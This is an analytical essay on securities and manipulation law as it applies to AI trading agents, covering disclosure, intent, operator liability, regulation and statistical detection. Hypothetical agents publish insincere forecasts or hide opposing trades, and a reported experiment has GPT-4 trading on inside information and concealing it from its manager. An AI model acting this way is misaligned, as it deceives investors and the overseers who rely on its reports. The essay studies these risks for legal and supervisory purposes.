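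Another likely ground for appeal is an instruction that let jurors consider whether Left should have disclosed his plan to close his positions. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, argues that the judge applied *Omnicare* too broadly. Citron was not selling its own shares and, in Block's view, owed no special duty to people who read its tweets.

Block is right that *Omnicare* was about a company describing itself. The Ninth Circuit's 2017 decision was too, so it doesn't settle how the rule applies to outsiders. *Gallagher* deals with outsiders, but it is a trial court decision from New York and doesn't bind judges in California. Left told Semafor that people didn't understand how important his case was to free speech (*Short seller Andrew Left will appeal fraud conviction*).

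The practical worry is that honest critics will stop publishing. Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026) describes the case as a threat to short selling. If critics stop, overpriced or fraudulent companies could take longer to expose. But short sellers can still publish if they describe their plans, and several already do.

### What short sellers now disclose

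Short sellers began changing their disclaimers after prosecutors charged Left in 2024. Institutional Investor reports that Muddy Waters used to say it intended to start closing "a substantial majority" of its short positions when it published. The firm has since added "possibly all".

Another firm, Kerrisdale Capital, told readers to assume that it had shorted "lots and lots" of a company's shares just before publishing and would buy them back right afterwards. This warning is probably safer than saying that the firm "may" trade. But if a firm attaches the same warning to every report, readers can't tell which positions it plans to close immediately.

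An AI forecaster could easily make a better disclosure by generating a new one for each forecast from its account records, stating its current holding and any pending orders. It would need to update the disclosure if its plans changed before publication. The disclosure might also reduce its influence over readers, which would suggest that the information was material.

### Four examples with AI agents

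The following invented examples use the figures from earlier sections and assume that the state of mind each law requires is present.

**A false forecast.** An agent holds 10,000 rate-cut contracts on Kalshi. It privately estimates a 42% chance of a cut but publishes 60%, and the price rises five cents, which gains it $500. This is the clearest case because the market falls under Rule 180.1, the agent doesn't hold the opinion it published, and the contract's price depends on the probability of a cut. The small profit could affect the penalty, but it isn't a defence. The forecast would still be false if the agent had disclosed its contracts.

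**A sincere forecast with an undisclosed opposing trade.** An agent owns 50,000 shares that trade at $20. It honestly values them at $23 each and publishes that number, but it has already placed an order to sell them all at $20.30. If the forecast came with the words "we are buyers", the case would resemble Left's Nvidia trade. If the agent said nothing about its trading, US authorities would have to argue that recommending the share implied that it wasn't about to sell, or that the whole plan was a scheme to defraud. In the EU, the agent has a serious legal problem either way, because it held a position, voiced an opinion and profited from the effect on the price without disclosing its conflict of interest.

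Suppose instead that the agent had no order in place, and sold only when the price unexpectedly reached $24, which is above its own valuation. A US case would then be much weaker. The EU case would remain, because it depends on the undisclosed position, not on when the agent decided to sell.

**A disclosed position.** The same agent publishes $23 and adds, "We own 50,000 shares and have an order to sell all of them at $20.30." This is probably lawful in all three jurisdictions if $23 is the agent's sincere forecast. Readers may wonder why the agent would sell shares at $20.30 if it values them at $23, and they can discount the forecast accordingly.

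But the disclosure has to reach the same people as the forecast. If the agent posts the disclosure on a website but sends clients' trading programs a data feed containing only "$23", the clients may never see it. The EU rule requires disclosure to the public in a "proper and effective way", and a disclosure separated from the forecast might not qualify.

**Selective publication.** The agent described earlier owns shares in twenty companies, and it publishes its ten forecasts above the consensus but withholds the ten below. All twenty are sincere. Withholding the ten is probably lawful by itself under US law, because *Macquarie* doesn't require a forecaster to publish everything it knows. But the publication becomes a half-truth if the agent calls the ten published forecasts "our forecasts for the quarter", or says that analysts are too pessimistic according to its model, when the model's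 forecasts were below the consensus as often as above it.

Scheme liability is also possible, particularly if the agent sold the other ten holdings before anyone else published bad news. But selling based on its own research is normal investing, so a supervisor would need evidence that the agent chose what to publish in order to mislead.

EU law gives the supervisor more grounds for a case. If the agent hid its holdings and profited when the ten published forecasts raised prices, each of those forecasts could break Article 12. If the agent disclosed its holdings, the supervisor could still argue that it hadn't presented its recommendations objectively. The required list of past recommendations wouldn't reveal the problem, because it includes only what the agent published.

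## Establishing intent and responsibility when the trader is an AI

Even if an investigator shows that an agent valued a share at $20, published a forecast of $23 and made $15,000 for its owner, whether anyone broke the law can still depend on what someone knew or intended. Courts can't fine or imprison a program, so the knowledge or intent has to be that of a person or company. The usual candidates are the operator that runs the agent, the developer that built its model and the broker that carries out its trades.

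### What a person must have known or intended

Manipulation laws require different states of mind:

| State of mind | What an authority has to prove | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wanted others to trade because of the statement | Section 9(a)(4) (US), which also requires a reason to believe the statement was misleading |
| Knowledge | The person knew the statement was misleading | Section 89 (UK) |
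| Recklessness | The person went ahead despite a serious, obvious risk that it was misleading | Rules 10b-5 and 180.1 (US), section 89 (UK) |
| "Ought to have known" | A reasonable person in that position would have known | Article 12 (EU), on misleading information |
| None | The person profited from an opinion while hiding a position | Article 12 (EU), on published opinions |

US lawyers call the guilty state of mind in securities fraud scienter, which DLA Piper (2026) summarises as intent to defraud or recklessness. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that carelessness isn't enough under Rule 10b-5. The Court has never decided whether recklessness is enough, but the federal appeals courts accept it. They generally require a danger so obvious that the person must have been aware of it.

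The SEC can sometimes win by proving only carelessness. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed this under parts of another law, section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers people who offer or sell securities. That law fits fairly well when an agent talks up a share and then sells it, but not when an agent talks a share down to buy it cheaply.

The EU test is easier to meet than scienter. If an agent's logs show an estimate of 42% on the day it published 60%, a regulator can argue that the operator ought to have known the published figure was misleading, even if nobody opened the logs. This test applies to fines and other administrative penalties. The EU requirement that member states criminalize serious manipulation covers only intentional cases.

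### Why a reward-driven agent fits these tests badly

The trader in Byrd's social media experiment didn't know that it was choosing the mood of posts, so it is hard to say that its purpose was to mislead readers, or that it knew they existed. Recklessness doesn't fit either, because it requires disregarding a known risk. The trader's pursuit of profit doesn't show intent to mislead, because honest traders pursue profit too.

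An LLM agent can come closer to stating its intent, because it may write that it is publishing a 60% forecast to lift the price. That sentence is useful evidence of intent, but it doesn't prove it. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's explanation as a claim to test in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. They point out that when developers train a model on trading results, the reward also shapes its written reasoning, so the reasoning isn't a record of how the model reached its decision.

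The written reasons can also make a trade look more innocent than it was. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues review, researchers pressured GPT-4 to produce trading results and gave it inside information. The model used the information more often than not, and usually concealed this when explaining the trade to its manager.

Even perfect knowledge of what went on inside the program would not settle the case, because courts must establish a person's state of mind. They can connect a person's earlier decision to a program's later act, as they did with the decoy orders placed by Michael Coscia's program. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known. Both programs did what their designers had specified, but an agent trained on rewards can do something that no designer foresaw.

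The operator may still be responsible, since it chose the reward, let the agent publish to people who could move the price, and kept the profit. If it knew this setup could teach the agent to mislead and did nothing about it, it may have been reckless even if it never wanted a false forecast.

The risks an operator ought to know about also change over time. In 2026, lawyers at Ropes & Gray published an article on AI and market manipulation in the *New York Law Journal*. The firm's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) reports that the article cites academic studies in which agents discovered collusive and manipulative strategies without human direction. A firm that deployed such an agent in 2015 could plausibly have called this behaviour unforeseeable, but that claim is much harder to make now that law firms are writing about it.

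### An operator who tells the agent to mislead

The next three invented cases differ only in the conduct of a fund that runs an agent on an outside developer's model and trades through a broker. In each case, the agent owns 50,000 shares, values them at $20 each and publishes an estimate of $23. It sells the shares after the price rises by 30 cents, for a gain of $15,000.

A fund manager who instructs an AI agent to publish an inflated value so that the fund can sell at a higher price is committing ordinary fraud, with the agent as the tool. The best evidence of intent is the instruction itself, proof of who wrote it, and any sign that the manager had already planned the sale. Courts would normally treat the manager's intent as the fund's, because the manager was doing the fund's work for its benefit.

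The SEC can pursue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help to a fraud, but the developer isn't liable just because it sold a general-purpose model. An investigator should therefore check whether the developer customised the agent for the fraud or received alerts about the misuse. Investors can't bring this claim, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) ruled out private lawsuits for aiding securities fraud.

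The broker may have seen only the orders. Its position would be worse if it had also distributed the forecasts to its customers, or had noticed that the fund sold after each forecast and asked no questions.

The law is less settled when the instruction is vague. Suppose the manager writes, "Publish forecasts that maximise the value of our holdings." That could mean choosing which honest research to release, but publishing false forecasts is also an obvious way to comply. The manager's reaction to the first misleading forecast might show which one they meant.

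Investors would also have to show who made the statement. The Supreme Court held in *Janus* (2011) that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to publish it. If the agent writes and publishes without review, the fund is the most plausible maker, since the forecast appears under its name and it could have stopped the agent. Courts have rarely had to consider that argument.

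### An operator who ignores a failed test

Now suppose the manager never asked for a false forecast. Before launch, an engineer ran a swapped-position test, which gives an agent the same evidence with different positions. The agent published a forecast of $23 when it owned the shares and $17 when it was short. The engineer described the problem in a memo, and the head of trading launched the agent anyway.

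This is a strong case for recklessness if the investigator can show who read the memo and what they did next. According to a Law360 article on lawsuits over exaggerated AI claims, investors present internal memos as conclusive evidence, and defendants should reply that a company that documents its concerns is working as it should. That reply is reasonable for a fund that fixed the agent or delayed the launch, but not for one that filed the memo and carried on. Supervisors should avoid treating the memo itself as proof of guilt, because that would give firms a reason to stop testing.

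A low failure rate may not help the fund. Suppose 3 of 1,000 test forecasts were misleading, and the agent publishes 800 forecasts a month. If the rate stays the same, the chance of at least one misleading forecast in a month is:

1 − 0.997^800 ≈ 91%

The fund didn't know which forecast would mislead, but it had good reason to expect that one would. Whether that is recklessness or a tolerable error rate is unsettled. The answer probably depends partly on the cost of fixing the problem and how often the fund's human analysts produce misleading forecasts.

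Knowledge may also be spread across the firm. The engineer knew about the fault but didn't approve the launch, while the head of trading may never have opened the memo. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked for scienter in the individuals who made or approved a statement, or supplied information for it, and refused to combine what different employees knew. The Second Circuit held in *Dynex* (2008) that investors can sometimes establish a company's scienter without identifying a guilty individual. The choice between these approaches matters more when the agent publishes on its own, because there may be no individual who made the statement.

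The developer's tests could shift responsibility. If the developer found the fault and warned the fund, the case against the fund is stronger. If the developer concealed the result and advertised the agent as unbiased, it may have made a misleading statement itself. An investigator also needs the model's update history, because vendors change hosted models and the version the fund tested may not be the one that published the forecast. For the broker, the equivalent of the memo is an internal alert or an exchange's inquiry, like those JPMorgan failed to act on properly.

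### An operator who took reasonable care

In the last version, the fund ran the same tests and found nothing. It also monitored the agent's forecasts and limited its positions. The fund discovered the $23 forecast after the sale and stopped the agent within an hour.

A Rule 10b-5 case would probably fail, because nobody intended to mislead readers or ignored an obvious risk. A claim based on carelessness should fail too. In the EU, the fund could argue that no reasonable firm would have known the forecast was misleading. But it could still be liable if it hadn't disclosed its 50,000 shares, because the rule on published opinions applies regardless of what the fund knew about the forecast.

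It is unclear how much care an operator must take, but telling the agent to follow the rules is probably not enough. In the insider trading experiment, the strongest instruction not to trade illegally reduced the rate to nearly zero but did not eliminate it. Ren and colleagues also describe a test with 36 attempts to get an agent to make unauthorised trades. An agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. When separate software checked permission before every trade, the system accepted none and still allowed all eight legitimate trades. The test covered trades, not forecasts, but it is a reason to doubt that an operator took enough care if the only precaution was an instruction in the prompt.

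The fund can plead ignorance only until it discovers the gap. If it then leaves the forecast online and sells more shares, it is no longer innocent. Some US courts also recognise a duty to correct a statement that was false when made.

Readers who overpaid would struggle to recover their money from anyone else. US courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so suing the developer for careless training would be difficult. The fund might have a claim under its contract with the developer, but that wouldn't compensate readers. The broker would face little liability if it had run the risk controls the SEC requires of brokers with direct access to exchanges. The careful fund could therefore keep the $15,000 it made from a misleading forecast.

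### Whether the law still needs intent

Scholars identified this problem before LLM agents existed. Yesha Yadav argued in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that intent, negligence and strict liability all work poorly for algorithmic trading. An algorithm can do harm that nobody intended, careful programmers still make mistakes, and the resulting losses could be more than a small trading firm can pay.

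Yavar Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) concentrates on systems that even their creators can't explain. If the creators couldn't predict what a system would do, its conduct is weak evidence of what they intended. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale, in which courts would keep the usual tests when people supervise an AI or can see how it works, and relax them when it is opaque or acts alone. A fund that let an agent publish unsupervised could then be liable on weaker evidence of intent.

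In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) apply a similar argument to trading. They say concepts such as intent and causation "can arguably cease to function" when autonomous black boxes trade. They also note that the law already expects trading algorithms to be predictable, controllable and explainable. A supervisor may therefore have a case against a firm that can't explain its agent, even without proof of manipulation.

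Fletcher (2021), in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, would drop the scienter requirement and focus on the resulting harm. Fletcher argues that current law gives wrongdoers an incentive to hide behind algorithms, and doubts that making algorithms more transparent would be enough.

LLM agents have made the debate more urgent. *Agentic AI and securities law* (Davis Polk, 2026) summarises articles by Joe Hall, a partner at the firm, who argues that manipulation law assumes "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". According to the summary, he wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving the problem to trial-and-error enforcement. OpenAI's agents then hacked a third party without human instruction. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks whether anything could substitute for scienter if no person is behind a financial crime.

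These arguments are strongest for the careful fund and weaker where somebody gave an instruction or ignored a warning, and those cases may be common. Using a program can also make intent easier to prove, because an operator's prompts and test results may survive when a conversation between two traders would not. So the case for replacing the intent requirement seems weaker than the case for supplementing it to cover cases like the careful fund's.

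### Liability without intent

The main objection to punishing harm is that honest forecasts also cause it. An honest forecaster who is right 70% of the time and publishes 1,000 forecasts a year will miss 300. If each miss costs readers $15,000, the forecaster would owe $4.5 million a year under a rule based only on harm. Few people would publish forecasts on those terms, so readers would lose the accurate ones too.

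A narrower rule would drop the requirement of intent but still require that the forecast was misleading. The operator would be liable whenever its agent published a forecast that differed from the agent's private estimate and the operator profited from the difference, so the careful fund would have to give up its $15,000. An honest forecast that turned out to be wrong would not create liability, because it would match the agent's private estimate.

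That rule would miss an agent that publishes a sincere forecast but hides a trade against it, unless the rule also covered omissions. It would reward operators for building agents that keep no record of their private estimates, so it would also have to require such a record.

Strict liability may also deter less than it seems to. If the chance of detection is 2% and the operator only has to return its $15,000 gain, the expected cost is $300. The operator would have to pay $750,000 when caught for the expected cost to equal the gain, which is a harsh penalty for a firm that was not careless. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* makes the related criticism that EU law fails to make wrongdoers bear the costs of manipulation by AI traders. It adds that manipulation is hard to detect in fragmented markets that cross borders.

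Under a negligence rule, an operator would be liable if it skipped worthwhile precautions. Suppose $50,000 of testing would cut an agent's misleading forecasts from ten a year to two, and each one costs readers $15,000. The testing would prevent $120,000 of losses a year, so skipping it looks careless. The careful fund would keep its profit under this rule, but other operators would have a reason to copy its precautions.

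Operators of agents that trade on forecasts could have duties as well. Schwartz (2026), writing about antitrust law in the *Stanford Law Review*, proposes that firms using pricing algorithms owe a duty of care over how easily those algorithms can be misled. A similar duty in financial markets would fall on the operator of an agent that buys whenever it reads an optimistic forecast. This duty shouldn't excuse the publisher of a misleading forecast, but it could reduce the number of agents that are easy to mislead.

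Regulators can also require testing and supervision, and punish firms that neglect them. This avoids the problem of honest errors, because the offence is failing to test rather than making a wrong forecast, and it lets regulators act before anyone loses money. But a firm could run every required test and still release an agent that misleads people in a way the tests didn't cover.

### What supervisors already require

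The EU has gone furthest in this direction. Its RTS 6 regulation requires investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time and keep records. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a briefing on 26 February 2026 to help national authorities supervise algorithmic trading more consistently, including trading that uses AI.

According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms must test that their algorithms don't facilitate abusive practices. They must also retest after any change that could alter an algorithm's behaviour, and record and approve the change. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* says only that it would be good practice to consider retesting after the changes the briefing lists. On either reading, a fund has a reason to repeat its tests when a vendor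 updates the agent's model.

The firm also remains fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others, according to Ren and colleagues, so the fund couldn't answer a supervisor by blaming the developer. But these rules cover algorithms that place orders, so a separate program that only publishes forecasts may fall outside them, even if the same firm owns both. A supervisor would need to ask for tests of the two programs together, because the incentive to mislead comes from combining them.

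By contrast, US bank regulators have left generative and agentic AI out of their new guidance on managing the risks of models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced their earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the new text, which excludes these kinds of AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the models it covers, failing to follow the guidance won't lead to supervisory criticism, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

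The exclusion doesn't exempt banks from managing these risks. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that existing expectations still apply and that more guidance is coming. But until it arrives, an examiner has no specific standard for judging whether a bank tested its trading agent well enough.

Brokers' responsibility is even less clear. In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents that can place orders without approval of each trade (Robinhood, 2026). It warned that these agents may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that Robinhood also says it doesn't control, supervise or audit them.

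On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about such products and asked for answers by 31 July. They asked what liability developers bear when their agents trade, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations. They also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information or social media rumours. The answers would help decide who is responsible in all three invented cases. In a blog post, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, elmerdata.ai (2026) reported finding no public reply from the SEC as of 13 August.

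FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had already rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime and told firms to expect scrutiny of how they govern and explain their models.

Other regulators have acted since. In November, *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that Hong Kong's securities regulator was preparing guidance that would preserve human accountability. On 7 December, FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, published its 2027 oversight report. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), the report suggests keeping detailed activity logs, establishing clear authority to shut agents down and giving them no access to trading systems.

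If FINRA intends that last suggestion to cover customers' agents, it is hard to reconcile with products built to let agents trade. The suggestions aren't binding rules, but a broker that ignored them would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

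## Looking for manipulation in publication and trading records

A regulator, exchange or broker usually has to decide whether to investigate an agent before it can see the agent's code, prompts or private estimates. It may have only the agent's posts and its owner's trading records. These are much more informative together, because optimistic forecasts or a sale after a price rise could each look ordinary alone.

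### Putting the records on one timeline

The timeline should include posts, orders, positions and prices. For each post, an examiner should record when the first version appeared, any edits or deletions, and whether paying clients received it earlier. For each order, the examiner should record both when the agent placed it and when it traded. Suppose an agent publishes a forecast at 10:00 and sells 50,000 shares at 10:20. If it placed the sell order at 9:55, it had decided to sell before it published.

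Imprecise timestamps can make this comparison unreliable. A website may show the time of a post only to the minute, and firms may time-stamp manual orders only to the second, as FINRA (2026) noted in a June letter to the SEC. Some programs react to headlines within seconds, so an examiner may not be able to tell which event came first in a busy minute.

A list of trades doesn't show what the owner held at the start. If the records begin with a sale of 50,000 shares, the owner may have sold shares it held or gone short. The two cases would give it reasons to exaggerate in opposite directions. The examiner therefore needs a starting balance that includes options and contracts on other exchanges whose value depends on the same forecast.

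Finally, the examiner should subtract the price change that would probably have happened anyway. Suppose a $20 share rises 30 cents, or 1.5%, after a forecast. If the whole market rose 1% in the same hour and the share usually moves with it, the forecast can explain only about 10 cents of the rise. The owner's apparent gain on 50,000 shares then falls from $15,000 to $5,000, and other company news could explain some of that.

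### The warning pattern

The most suspicious sequence has five steps. The agent builds a position, publishes a forecast, sees the price move in its favour, exits quickly, and the price later moves back. Andrew Left's Nvidia trade went through all five in two days. But every step also has an innocent explanation:

| Step | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a position | It traded on its own honest research | Whether the size or speed was unusual for this agent |
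| Publishes a forecast | It publishes on a regular schedule | Whether it changed the schedule or withheld unfavourable forecasts |
| Price moves its way | The forecast contained real news, or other news arrived | How the market and similar companies moved |
| Exits quickly | The price reached its estimate, it hit a risk limit, or it had disclosed the plan | When it placed the order, and how the exit price compares with the forecast |
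| Price moves back | Readers overreacted, or circumstances changed | Whether this happens after most of its forecasts |

Honest forecasters will sometimes produce the whole sequence. Suppose a fund always buys before it publishes, the price then rises 60% of the time, the fund sells within a day 20% of the time, and the price falls back half the time. If these events are independent, 6% of the fund's honest forecasts (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5) will show the whole sequence.

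The agent's other trades make a better comparison. If it holds a share for 20 days on average when it publishes nothing but for only two hours when it publishes a forecast, ordinary caution doesn't easily explain the difference. Michael Coscia's order records were similarly revealing because he treated his large and small orders so differently. A fund that tells readers it will close its position on publication, as Muddy Waters does, can readily explain a quick exit.

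### Testing whether the errors help the position

An examiner with a long list of forecasts can also check whether they tend to be wrong in the direction that helps the owner. For each forecast:

signed error = direction × (published probability − outcome)

The direction is 1 if the owner gains when the price rises and −1 if the owner gains when it falls. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an agent holds rate-cut contracts and publishes a 60% chance of a cut, its signed error is 0.6 if there is no cut and −0.4 if there is one.

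If the agent's errors have nothing to do with its positions, the signed errors should average about zero. If it shifts every forecast five points in its own favour, they should average about 0.05. The number of independent forecasts needed to detect this is roughly:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ bias)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real bias. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the examiner needs about 500 forecasts. For events with a probability near 50%, the standard deviation is closer to 0.5, and the examiner needs about 780.

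Large lies are much easier to detect than small ones, unless they are rare. An examiner would need only about 60 forecasts to detect an agent that always published 60% when it correctly believed 42%. But if the agent exaggerated by 18 points in just one forecast out of ten, the average bias would be 1.8 points and the examiner would need about 6,000 forecasts. Testing the forecasts with the largest positions separately may help, provided the examiner chooses them before looking at the errors.

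The forecasts also have to be independent. Suppose an agent publishes forecasts for ten contracts on each central bank meeting, and the errors on any two have a correlation of 0.5. The examiner then needs 5.5 times as many forecasts, or about 2,750 instead of 500. An agent that covers hundreds of small markets a week might publish that many in a few months. One that forecasts the earnings of 50 companies each quarter would need two and a half years to publish even 500.

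### How an honest trader can fail the test

The test is seriously flawed because traders choose their own positions. An honest trader buys where its estimate is high, and its estimate is often high because it has made a mistake.

Suppose a large number of contracts cost 50 cents each and every event has a 50% chance. An honest agent makes random errors, so it estimates 60% for half of them and 40% for the rest. It buys the first group, bets against the second and publishes its estimates. Its forecasts are ten points too high for the contracts it bought and ten points too low for those it bet against. The average signed error is 0.10, twice the bias in the earlier example, though the agent hasn't lied. With about 200 forecasts, the test would have an 80% chance of flagging it.

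Auction bidders have the same problem, since the winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's worth. An agent can avoid it by giving the market price enough weight. Here, an agent that learned from its record would move its estimates back to 50%. An agent that doesn't is overconfident, but it isn't committing fraud.

An examiner can distinguish honest mistakes from manipulation by comparing the agent's published forecasts with its private estimates, because an honest mistake appears in both. This requires access to the agent, which the next section covers. Without that access, an examiner can look at positions the agent didn't choose, such as shares the fund already owned when it installed the agent. The agent's mistakes didn't influence those positions, so honest errors in its forecasts shouldn't line up with them.

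How the owner makes its money is also informative, because an honest trader loses money on its own mistakes. The agent in this example bought contracts for 50 cents that were worth 50 cents, so it breaks even on average if it holds them until the events are decided. If it instead always sells once its forecasts have pushed the prices up to 55 cents, it earns five cents a contract from its readers' reactions. Selling at 55 cents would also be odd for an agent that really valued the contracts at 60, unless it needed the money or had reached a risk limit.

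### Why most alerts could be false

As with spoofing, most alerts will be false if manipulation is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 episodes are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 45 | 5 |
| Honest | 199 | 9,751 |

Only 45 of the 244 alerts (18%) are correct. If each alert takes a day to investigate, the supervisor spends 199 days on honest forecasters. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.45% of honest episodes.

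A second check with the same accuracy would leave about 41 correct alerts and four false ones, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. The two checks' mistakes will often be related. For example, a fund that honestly discloses its quick exits could set off any detector that looks for quick exits.

The error-direction test also produces false alarms when a supervisor uses it on many agents. Among 1,000 agents whose errors are unrelated to their positions, about 25 would show a statistically significant bias towards their own positions by chance. An alert justifies requesting more records, but a supervisor who treats it as proof will usually accuse the wrong people.

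### Anonymous attacks on companies

The best-known research combining publication and trading records is by Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia. *Short and Distort* (Mitts, 2020) examined 1,720 articles, published between 2010 and 2017, in which human authors using pseudonyms attacked mid-sized and large companies. Share prices fell after the articles and then sharply recovered. Mitts estimated the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion, or about $11.7 million per article.

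A price could also fall and recover because readers overreact to bad news. To test this, Mitts compared the pseudonymous articles on Seeking Alpha with similar ones published there under real names. He also looked at trading in put options, which gain value when a share falls, and call options, which gain value when it rises. *Short and Distort* (2018), his summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that trading in puts exceeded trading in calls on the day a pseudonymous article appeared.

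Reuters' *Short & distort* reported that "extraordinary" options trading came before 86% of the pseudonymous posts. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often such trading happens when nobody publishes anything, so the comparison with real-name articles is more useful. Many of the short sellers also appeared to use options that expired quickly, as Left often did. Someone who expects a company to decline slowly has less reason to buy an option that expires within days, though such options are cheap.

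Mitts argues in an online appendix that coincidence can't easily explain why people bought puts before the articles appeared. That is reasonable, but an honest short seller would also buy puts before publishing. The later recovery in the share price is better evidence of manipulation. But authors who hide their names may choose riskier companies or make less certain claims, and matching the articles corrects only for differences the researcher has measured. Public options data also don't identify the buyers, so they can't show that the authors made the trades.

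In *Distorting the Shorts*, Carson Block (2022) disputes the conclusion. He argues that Mitts's own data show that investors largely thought the articles were correct, and that the authors' trading did not drive the price declines. The second point does little to weaken the study, because a misleading article can lower the price through its readers' trades. The first is more serious because, if most of the price declines were justified, a minority of bad articles may have produced the average recovery, and the study would be weak evidence about a typical anonymous critic.

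Both men have an interest in the argument. Block makes money by publishing attacks on companies. Institutional Investor's *A Top Prosecutor, a Short Seller’s Confession and a Columbia Professor* reports that Mitts worked for Farmland Partners, Burford Capital and Banc of California, all of which had clashed with short sellers. Mitts told The Japan Times (2022) that he wasn't opposed to short selling and that "it's important to have bears".

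### What US audit records contain

A regulator can see much more than Mitts could. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) database tracks each order in US shares and listed options from its origin, through any changes, to its execution or cancellation. It received 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 600 billion per trading day, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

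CAT gives each customer a coded identifier that stays the same across brokers. FINRA says these identifiers have exposed coordinated trading through accounts at different brokers that had no other apparent connection in the data. Mingran Wang split his false orders and real trades between two brokers, which an identifier like this could reveal. FINRA has also used the identifiers to clear customers whose trading looked suspicious when investigators could see only one account.

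No single exchange could do this, because the United States has 29 exchanges and FINRA says that more than 40% of share trading happens off exchanges. An exchange can still spot some cases on its own, as Kalshi did when George Santos posted about his own contracts.

CAT no longer collects customers' names or addresses, so regulators have to request them from brokers, often through an older system called electronic blue sheets. Blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they wouldn't show that an agent had placed its sell order five minutes before it published. A separate daily report gives each account's options positions at the start and end of the day, which can supply the starting balance.

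Long investigations may lose their earliest trading records. In March, the SEC (2026) allowed the system's operators to delete records more than three years old. An examiner who needs two and a half years of earnings forecasts would then have only about six months before the operators could delete the earliest trades.

The SEC has proposed running the Consolidated Audit Trail itself. Exchanges and brokers would send it substantially the same data as before, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026), so the change would affect costs and control more than what an examiner can find. The proposal is open for comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

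Some tools that search trading data use AI. Nasdaq announced in 2019 that it had added deep learning, which trains large neural networks to recognise patterns, to the surveillance of its US stock market. FINRA has since used the same technique to look for manipulation. The SEC's Market Abuse Unit searches for traders who are improbably successful across different securities. Such a search might find an agent that keeps selling at the right moment, but it can't connect the sales to the agent's forecasts unless the data includes those forecasts.

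### Detecting manipulative posts

Researchers have also tried to find manipulation by starting with the posts. In *Hide-and-Shill*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 100,000 Twitter posts about cryptocurrencies, the 600,000 comments below them and the prices of the tokens. The detector examined the text, the network of users and the market data. About 90% of the items it flagged were manipulative according to the researchers' labels, and it found 91% of the manipulative items. For a simple rule-based system, the figures were 55% and 62%.

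Those results would probably be worse where manipulation is rarer. Shi and colleagues labelled 8.7% of their threads as manipulative. If the same share of their test data was manipulative, the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of honest items. In a set of 10,000 items, 50 of them manipulative, it would then produce about 46 correct alerts and 96 false ones.

The labels are another reason for caution. Shi and colleagues chose them partly by looking for unusual surges in price and trading volume, and then gave the detector market data, so it may have learned to recognise surges that the researchers had already treated as a sign of manipulation. This approach could flag a post that happened to come before a legitimate surge and miss a misleading post that nobody acted on.

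The training also gave a larger reward for a correct answer when a larger price move followed, so a post before a 50% move counted about 41 times as much as one before a 1% move. Small distortions can earn a manipulator the most per dollar spent, but the training gave the detector little reward for finding them.

The detector coped fairly well with disguised language. Shi and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-32B write 1,000 manipulative posts without giveaway phrases, and the detector missed 108 of them. But they had also trained it on posts by the same model, so it might miss more posts by another writer. They had collected the real posts by searching for words such as "airdrop" and "100x return", which a misleading forecast of a 60% chance of a rate cut need not contain.

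The detector's listed inputs don't include the posters' positions either. It might flag promotional writing, but it can't show whether the author secretly planned to sell. A regulator could use it to choose which posts to compare with trading records.

### What outside records can miss

Anonymous accounts make it hard to match a forecast with its author's trades. Mitts (2018), an earlier version of the study, compared writing styles and found signs that authors switched to new names after they lost credibility. AI could weaken this method, because a language model can write in a different style under each name. It could also cause false matches, since unrelated people who use the same model may publish similar prose.

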